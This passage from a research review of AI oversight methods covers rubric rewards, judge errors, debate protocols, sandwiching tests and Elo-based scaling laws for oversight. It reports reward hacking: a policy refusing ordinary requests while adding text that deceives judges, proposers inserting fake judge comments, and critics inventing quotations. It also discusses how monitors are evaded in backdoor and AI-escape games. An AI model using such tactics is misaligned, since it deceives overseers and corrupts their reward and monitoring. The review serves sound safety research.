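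| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

In medicine, the policy's score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while its score from the weak judge used in training kept rising. The panel's scores show that something had gone wrong with the weak judge. The rising share of bad credits doesn't show this on its own, because the share could also rise if the policy simply ran out of real improvements, leaving the judge's mistakes as the main source of new credits. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters did better overall, but their share of bad credits rose by about as much.

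The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the judge's error in each of 53,447 cases, then sorted the descriptions by type. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit even though the answer met only some of them, as with the blood test. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. For example, an answer that suggests a low dose of iron may imply that there are side effects without naming any. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched too loosely and might accept "iron is important for energy" as a claim that supplements reduce fatigue. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in similar proportions for both.

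These are mistakes on small, simple questions. Most people could tell whether an answer names a side effect, but even easy questions like this need a judge that reads carefully.

Fan and Yoon tested this more directly by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and having GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact answer. The newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

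The panel can also be wrong. Its members agree with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but all three are language models and may make the same mistakes.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The strong judge's medical run looks like a success by most of these measures. The policy's score also rose from 0.214 to 0.316 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. (With the weak judge, it peaked at 0.293 and fell back to 0.277.)

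Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric in front of them, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They gave these average ratings when they had no rubric:

| Rated from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
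| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded getting facts right or avoiding faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 to about 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

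For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. This suggests that the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. This is only a correlation, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by retraining the model with better-balanced rubrics.

The comparison is also less neutral than "without a rubric" suggests, because the judges still rated five named qualities before giving an overall score. They also had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These few general criteria covered the faults that the long, specific rubric had missed. No doctors compared the two models' answers.

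The trained model's overall rating was only about 0.2 points lower than the original model's on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.0 points lower on the researchers' own prompts. This may be partly because HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to accuracy and avoiding faults.

Judging errors and omitted criteria both contributed to the decline. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, switching from the weak judge to the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in the medical runs and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining loss is hard to attribute to the judge's mistakes alone. Leike and colleagues hoped to prevent this kind of loss with an exhaustive decomposition, and the neglected aspects here seem to have been length and accuracy.

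### Real gains, early in training

Rubrics can still be useful as rewards, at least early in training. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, grade answers to new prompts every 20 steps. Scores from both judges rose at first, so the policy was improving. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

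Rubrics can also improve on a reward that checks only the final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. Many of these questions have a checkable answer but also depend on details that the answer doesn't reveal. Where a criterion can be checked by a program, a language model extracts a value from the response without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. A judge handles the remaining criteria. With one set of training data, this method averaged 77.7 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for checking the final answer alone. With two other sets, the gains were 1.7 and 0.8 points. These gains are small, but they come from dividing the work as the second position recommends.

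### Judges that reason before they score

If careless reading is the problem, a judge that reasons before it scores might do better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with GPT-OSS-120B as their standard of quality. They used its scores to train smaller judges, which they then used to train policies. Some judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others first learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning.

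The policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned nearly full marks from those judges but poor marks from GPT-OSS-120B. Larger judges only delayed this. Liu and colleagues also gave a non-reasoning judge a rubric for every prompt. The rubrics raised its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 41.7 to 60.9 before the judge was trained, and from 87.8 to 89.7 afterwards, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The policy still exploited the judge. However, the judge used the rubric to reach one overall score, so this didn't test rewards that add up separate verdicts.

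Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored highly with GPT-OSS-120B. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 or so examples they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against this pattern, but the added text still misled GPT-OSS-120B.

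The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which the policy had never trained against. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The policy, a small model that refused to write, therefore ranked above Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. That policy also learned to deceive, and scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to the 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. Policies based on two Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, so whether a policy learns such an effective deception may depend on the model it started from.

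This is a problem for research on rubrics too. Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both detect reward hacking by looking for disagreement between the training judge and stronger judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the stronger judge agreed with the training judge because the policy's answers fooled both. A panel of models from three companies should be harder to fool than one model, but the surest test here was having a person read some of the answers.

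Separate verdicts on each rubric item might have helped, since a refusal contains almost nothing that a rubric for the prompt would list. But Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier case in which policies fooled rubric judges by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

### Repairs for judging errors

One simple fix is to stop training before the policy gets worse, which requires knowing when that will happen. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. When that likelihood stops rising, the policy has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. But the signal measures progress towards satisfying the rubric, so it can't detect what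 the rubric leaves out.

Yang and colleagues instead make the reward harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. This keeps a policy from relying on a single trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized". In the science experiment, the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model an average score late in training of 57.4% when about half the criteria were ignored, compared with 50.4% when all were used. Ordinary training had reached 67.5% around step 200, so the method slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

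Fan and Yoon change the grading so that the judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. If the judge gives the advice about the blood test 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.5 for content, the criterion earns at most 0.5. Because one judge supplies all three scores and could be wrong about all of them, the reward also depends on whether a small second model can answer factual questions from the response alone.

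After each stage of training, the method rewords criteria that the policy has been exploiting. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon report gains of 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary rubric training on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, but only about 2.5 to 3 points on difficult HealthBench conversations. PubMedQA questions have known answers, so the larger gains are weaker evidence about open-ended work. The revisions have to preserve the original rubric's meaning, so they can clarify an existing criterion, such as one about blood tests, but can't add a new one, such as one about tea.

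Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to test repairs like these by planting a known bias in the judge and seeing when a policy learns to exploit it. This is useful for studying judging errors, but it is little help with faults that nobody has thought of.

### Finding the missing criteria

*RubricArmor* (2026) similarly criticises earlier defences for acting during training and leaving the rubric's defects in place. It repairs the rubric before training starts. This should help with faults people can anticipate, but a policy may learn to exploit others during training.

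Another approach is to write the criteria after seeing the answers. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a judge compare two answers, list the important differences between them, and write weighted criteria for those differences. The judge then gives each criterion a score *v<sub>k</sub>* from −2, if the first answer is worse, to 2, if it is better. A program combines the scores:

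$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the answer with the false claim about tea is also longer and more complete than its rival. The judge might give it −2 for accuracy with a weight of 3, +1 for completeness with a weight of 2, and −1 for brevity with a weight of 1. Its score is then (−6 + 2 − 1) / 6, or about −0.83, so it loses. The fixed rubric in the earlier example could not penalise the false claim.

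During training, Jia and colleagues compare each answer with one drawn at random from the same group. This reveals a fault only if the two answers differ in it and the judge notices. If every answer repeats the claim about tea, there is no difference to turn into a criterion. As a policy's answers become more alike, the faults it repeats most consistently may be the hardest to find.

Jia and colleagues report the best results on four reward-model benchmarks and steady gains when their method replaces an ordinary reward model in training. The benchmarks use fixed sets of answers, though, and Liu and colleagues found that performance on such sets poorly predicts how well a judge works in training. The pairwise judges in Liu and colleagues' study could also be deceived, although those judges didn't write criteria for each pair.

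Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults and updating rubrics during training, but they didn't try either. Someone would still have to find the faults. A reader working without a list of criteria could look through samples for problems that are becoming more common, or training could reward an opponent in a debate for pointing them out. A new criterion could then apply to every later answer, much as a new test does for code. Anyone who can check medical claims could find out that longer answers contain more false ones. Finding what is missing from a rubric for safety research is much harder, because the reader, like the rubric, may miss the fault.

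## Whether debate keeps a weaker judge accurate

Rubric writers choose their questions before they know what the policy will learn to do. In debate, an opponent called the critic asks the questions after reading the answer, and it earns reward when the judge rejects that answer. The critic points to the step it rates weakest, and the judge examines that step instead of the whole answer. Debate is therefore a form of decomposed oversight in which the critic divides the work.

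### One exchange over a flawed proof

The faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 shows how this works. The proposer, the model that wrote the proof, wrongly factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative in this range.

The critic could attack the claim about the factors, but it challenges the factorisation because that is easier to settle. It asks the judge to try x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1 and the supposed factorisation equals −1. The judge can confirm both numbers without knowing how to factorise a cubic. The proposer loses if it defends its factorisation. It can instead switch to the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which the judge can also test and which makes the rest of the proof work.

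In longer work, the debaters may need several turns to narrow a dispute to a point the judge can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single call to a library. When the proposer cites the library's documentation, the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

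Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument is four levels deep, there are 10,000 claims at the bottom, but the debate follows one path and the judge settles only one of them. If that claim turns out to be true, the judge accepts the whole argument. This is safe only if a capable critic would have found a flaw if there were one.

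### Flaws that neither side can find

The main theoretical objection to debate is that a critic may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

Suppose the proposer claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The proposer divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. One of these claims is false. The critic knows this but can only guess which one, and if it guesses wrong, the judge sees it attack a true claim.

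In the earlier example of the primes up to 100, the critic could always find the false figure by counting. Here the judge could run the fast test too, but a long research argument may have no such shortcut. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw. A judge who distrusted every argument too long to check would also reject many honest ones.

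### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover–estimator debate, a protocol that doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. The prover divides its claim into subclaims as before. The estimator, which replaces the critic, assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims. The prover then picks one subclaim and commits to whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that the judge can decide. The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses that amount otherwise.

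For the 600-digit number, the estimator can answer that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each of the prover's claims then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero, which agrees with the fast test. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, and suppose the judge could check that range. The prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so its expected gain is

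$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Unless the prover knows where the factor is, it can't exploit the estimator's ignorance. It also gives up a reward that the protocol grants at the start for claims the estimator rates as likely.

An honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim that comes up and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance of a wrong conclusion must be at most ρε for some small number ρ.

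For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies support it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however many studies there are. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no two errors ever occur together, the proof is certain to contain an error.

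The protocol therefore suits arguments built from many pieces of evidence better than long proofs. A prover with only a fragile argument for a true claim may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish that argument from a false one. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover–estimator debate for the fuzzier ones, the division of labour recommended in the second position.

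The theory has been hard to get right. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability that had caused an error in the main theorem. An unreviewed post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, criticises the 2025 version for relying on independent evidence.

The guarantee against dishonest provers also has practical limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, but their bound on that computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. Their method for constructing the estimator also requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds a good estimator.

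### A test with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator, both starting as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The two models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger models from OpenAI and Google decided the final subclaims. The estimator learned to match these decisions, and the prover learned from its debate rewards through GRPO.

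Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much over 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and its behaviour barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't fit the way models learn, so training doesn't lead to honesty even though it may be the best strategy in theory.

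Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment can't establish this. In a sample debate between the three-billion-parameter models, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage. Debates between models that can't divide a question sensibly are poor evidence of whether they would divide one dishonestly. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow, didn't measure obfuscation, and say their results don't refute the theory. It remains unclear whether capable models would learn the strategies the theory predicts.

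### Critics that help some judges

Most experiments use a simpler kind of debate, in which the judge reads a whole solution and a critic's objections to it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether this format helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They did not train the debaters or the judge. They mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

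The measure of success was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Plain accuracy can overstate how well a judge does if it accepts every answer. When 60.8% of answers are right, such a judge is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 37.8 out of 100. The table gives the results from the June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which added mathematics.

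| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | With the proposer's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
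| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because debate clearly beat consultancy. But in one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer as it did with debate. Debate beat consultancy there because the proposer's defence misled the judge when there was no critic. Debate clearly helped in four rows compared with showing the judge only the answer, and a single critique produced nearly all of the gain.

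Where debate helped in the original study of code and logic, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many right answers the judge rejected. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability. A judge's own success at the task is a poor measure of that level. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and benefited greatly from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59.0% of the programming problems and gained nothing. These are different tasks, but the contrast fits the study's more specific explanation that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong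 ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The weakest judges summarised, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check.

Even the successful judges may not have checked much. On one measure, the Qwen3.5-35B judge was correct in 87.5% of cases when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of this drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly followed the critic. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer. A commenter objected that this was a more elaborate grader, not an adversarial debate, and Elasky accepted that it wasn't adversarial. A judge that mostly follows its critic could do well in this setup but badly with a critic trained to win.

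### Selecting answers that win debates

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated that training with best-of-N selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to a problem, and the researchers kept the one that a weaker judge model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored highest. Choosing from more solutions makes the winner more likely to exploit any weakness in the judge. The researchers generated 50 solutions per problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, so they could select critiques and rebuttals in the same way. Generating all of these cost about $500 per problem.

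The main results come from 28 problems in programming, visual logic puzzles and Lean proofs. When the judge saw only the solutions to programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic reduced this effect on the programming and Lean problems. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and logic puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean problems. On those, giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

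Selecting the most damaging critiques barely changed accuracy, which fits poorly with a theory that relies on a strong opponent. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive, because noise obscured small effects and stronger pressure on the proposer might have made a better critic useful. The judge also gave its verdict in a single word, and the debaters couldn't reason privately before writing. Some critics listed several objections and withdrew them before finding a real flaw, which would make a judge doubt that flaw too.

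### Training against an opponent

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, trained a policy model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model's verdicts supply the reward. The problems were similar to those on the AIME. Known answers were used to measure accuracy, but they affected the reward only in a comparison run with an ordinary checker.

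In the debate runs, one model learned to write both a solution as the proposer and a critique, capped at 50 to 150 words, as the critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. For example, if six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

When the policy trained directly on the judge's verdicts, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between direct training and the checker. The two-point gain in peak accuracy is small but unlikely to be chance. The stability matters more than the gain for tasks without known answers, because developers couldn't see the peak and stop training there.

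Under direct training, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of its outputs contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did later. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When training included a critic, the fake comments disappeared, though the proposer still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

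Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. One critique then protected the judge less well, but adding a rebuttal brought the policy's accuracy almost up to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique. In another test, they told the proposer to give wrong answers, but after training, accuracy was about as high as without the instruction. This is a mild test, because ignoring the instruction was the easiest way to earn reward.

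Changing only how solutions were presented did not help. When the researchers asked the proposer to write numbered steps, without adding a critic, accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary direct training and then fell rapidly. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster reward hacking.

### Critics that mislead the judge

The critic's behaviour was less reassuring. Some of its objections identified real gaps, but others were about ambiguities in the problem or called for rejection in bold type and capitals. With the handicapped judge, it invented quotations from the proposer. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward led it to attack them anyway.

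Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because developers would deploy only the proposer's first answer, so the critic is useful as long as it improves that answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. But in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

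Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on the MATH problems. The critic also learned to make spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy still rose. The measure J from the analysis of noisy checkers may explain this. If harsh critiques make the judge reject 60% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones, J is still 0.3, and right solutions receive more reward on average. If the critic wins nearly every debate, J approaches 0 and the proposer has nothing to learn from. The problems were easy for the Qwen model, so the researchers had limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

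DeepMind's results conflict with Arcadia Alignment's on whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn were no better than no critic. Both results may hold, because training can teach the proposer a new trick that a fixed critic can't adapt to, while best-of-N selection can't. DeepMind's experiment is closer to how developers would use debate, but Kenton and colleagues report this comparison only briefly.

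In these studies the judge always had the whole solution, and unlike in the software library example, no debate narrowed the dispute to one small claim. The studies are therefore better evidence that having an opponent helps than that recursive decomposition helps. Guan and Hou's debates did divide claims recursively, but their models weren't capable enough to do it well.

### Known answers as a stand-in for fuzzy tasks

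All of these experiments used tasks with known answers. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains that on fuzzy tasks, such as research proposals or experimental plans, nobody could tell whether the judge's labels were right. Failure on checkable tasks would also be discouraging for fuzzy ones, but success is less informative because known answers can make a protocol look better than it would on a fuzzy task.

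One reason is that the judge may be able to work out the answer itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could solve about two-thirds of DeepMind's problems alone, so it didn't always depend on the debate. But the task was unusually hard in another respect, because the judge had to rule on the final answer and not on the reasoning. In the p(x) example, the critic correctly objects to the factorisation, but the proposer's answer of 0 is also correct if the question is the smallest value of p(x), so a judge who notices the bad step still has to solve the problem.

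Researchers may also use the answers indirectly when they design the protocol. DeepMind's researchers added a word limit for the critic after seeing accuracy collapse without one. On a fuzzy task, they would have seen the critic winning debates without knowing whether its objections were good. A more demanding test would fix the rules on one set of tasks, train on a different set, and look at the answers only at the end.

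The best stand-ins are probably tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as Bowkis and colleagues recommend. Ajeya Cotra proposed such tests in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed the idea, which is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. To test debate as a source of reward, researchers could train one policy on non-experts' unaided verdicts and another on their verdicts after a debate, then have experts grade both without knowing which was which. A weaker model could replace the non-experts if people were too slow. The researchers would keep the experts' grades out of training and use them to check the policies, as they would use known answers in mathematics.

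For the literature review on iron supplements, for example, the judges could be careful readers without medical training, and doctors who know the trials could grade the finished reviews. Doctors would sometimes disagree, so the researchers would need to know how often two doctors agree before deciding how close the non-experts came to the doctors' verdicts.

The choice of questions also matters. If non-experts are only unsure, more judges or more time may be enough. A harder test would use questions to which most untrained readers confidently give the same wrong answer, because a model can learn in training to exploit a shared mistake. Some of these questions should require weighing conflicting evidence, such as six sound trials with different results. A critic that wins mathematical debates by pointing to a wrong calculation may not help much when there is no single decisive error to find.

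For fuzzy tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest the cheaper option of training with small models and replacing known answers with the judgments of a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. This would allow many more experiments. But a policy may deceive the stronger judge too, as in Liu and colleagues' study, so experts would still need to read a sample of the outputs.

Expert grades can't show directly whether debate works on problems beyond the experts' ability. Repeating an experiment with judges further and further below expert level would give some indication. If debate helped beginners as much as near-experts, there would be more reason to expect it to help experts judge work beyond their own ability. In a first result of this kind, DeepMind's handicapped judge needed a rebuttal as well as a critique to keep up with the normal judge, so even weaker judges may need longer debates.

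## Where capability is furthest ahead of oversight

Debate needs a judge who can follow the dispute, so it matters how far models are ahead of their judges, and in which domains. End-to-end models may be furthest ahead on some tasks that have no checker, but the absence of a checker doesn't imply that they are. Where they are, decomposed overseers would face the widest gap on the very tasks that developers want them for.

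### Two effects of a missing checker

The oversight gap in a domain is the difference between the hardest work a model can produce and the hardest work its overseer can judge reliably:

$$\text{gap} = \text{capability} - \text{oversight}$$

Without a checker, a person or another model has to judge the output, which usually weakens oversight. Capability usually falls too, because developers have a worse reward to train on, as Wei's law predicts. In DeepMind's debate experiments, for example, a policy trained directly on a judge's verdicts never became as accurate as one trained with a checker. The gap between capability and oversight widens only if oversight falls further than capability does.

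The scores in the table below are invented. They place capability and oversight on a single scale of difficulty from 0 to 100.

| | Capability | Oversight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition answers | 90 | 95 | −5 |
| Written proofs | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Research judgement | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Research judgement, if skill carries over | 70 | 35 | 35 |

The negative gap for competition answers means the overseer can judge harder problems than the model can solve. Research judgement has the lowest capability of the three domains but the widest gap. Its capability is 30 points below that of written proofs and its oversight is 40 points below, which makes its gap 10 points wider. If the lack of a checker had held capability to 38 instead of 50, the gap would have been 3 points, narrower than for proofs, even though oversight would have been no better.

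If skill learned in mathematics and code carries over to research and raises capability from 50 to 70, as in the last row, the gap grows from 15 points to 35. On these numbers, carry-over makes better oversight more urgent, even though it is the main hope of people who think checkers have made decomposition redundant. A decomposed overseer that raised oversight from 35 to 50 would have closed the original gap but would now leave a gap of 20 points. Some of the skill might also carry over to judging if the overseer is a model, but training a model further doesn't by itself improve human judges.

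Real research agents may still be closer to the lower figure. Experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues easily found serious flaws in both of the agents' papers, so those experts were still ahead of the agents.

Oversight can also become less effective while the overseer stays the same. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a more capable model has more misaligned strategies available to it, so researchers have more to test for and each strategy may be harder to detect. They also contrast alignment research with capabilities research, where a team can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. If they are right, the gap between capability and oversight could widen within AI research itself, as agents get better at capabilities research faster than anyone gets better at judging alignment research.

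### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability. They treat oversight as a game between a guard, which tries to prevent some bad outcome, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past the guard. Each model has a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the guard's rating is *E<sub>G</sub>* and the Houdini's is *E<sub>H</sub>*, the guard wins with probability

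$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, and a guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The ratings in each game depend on a model's general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that a game rating stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line as ability increases, and flattens again when more ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. If the guards' line is steeper than the Houdinis', progress in AI helps oversight more than evasion.

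In Engels and colleagues' debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge, acting as the guard, picked the winner without seeing the source text. On three of the four sets of questions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings did not. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues had expected debaters' ratings to stay flat because each debater faces an opponent. They find the pattern promising because it suggests that a good judge could stay accurate even when the debaters are very persuasive.

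They then estimated the chance of success when the overseer starts 400 points below its target in general ability. They allowed a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, much as in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine.

| Game | The guard's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | Guard | 51.7% |
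| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a flaw planted in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others because a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. A judge this far behind therefore gains almost nothing from the debate. This fits the later evidence that critics help only judges above some level of capability.

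A chain of overseers can help because each step is easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that guards (the overseers) and Houdinis (the models they oversee) gain equally from general ability, and that a guard would be 400 Elo points ahead of an equally able Houdini. Against a Houdini 400 points more able, the guard has no lead and wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each step succeeds about 76% of the time and both succeed about 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 56%. Engels and colleagues found that a single step works best when the game favours a Houdini over an equally able guard.

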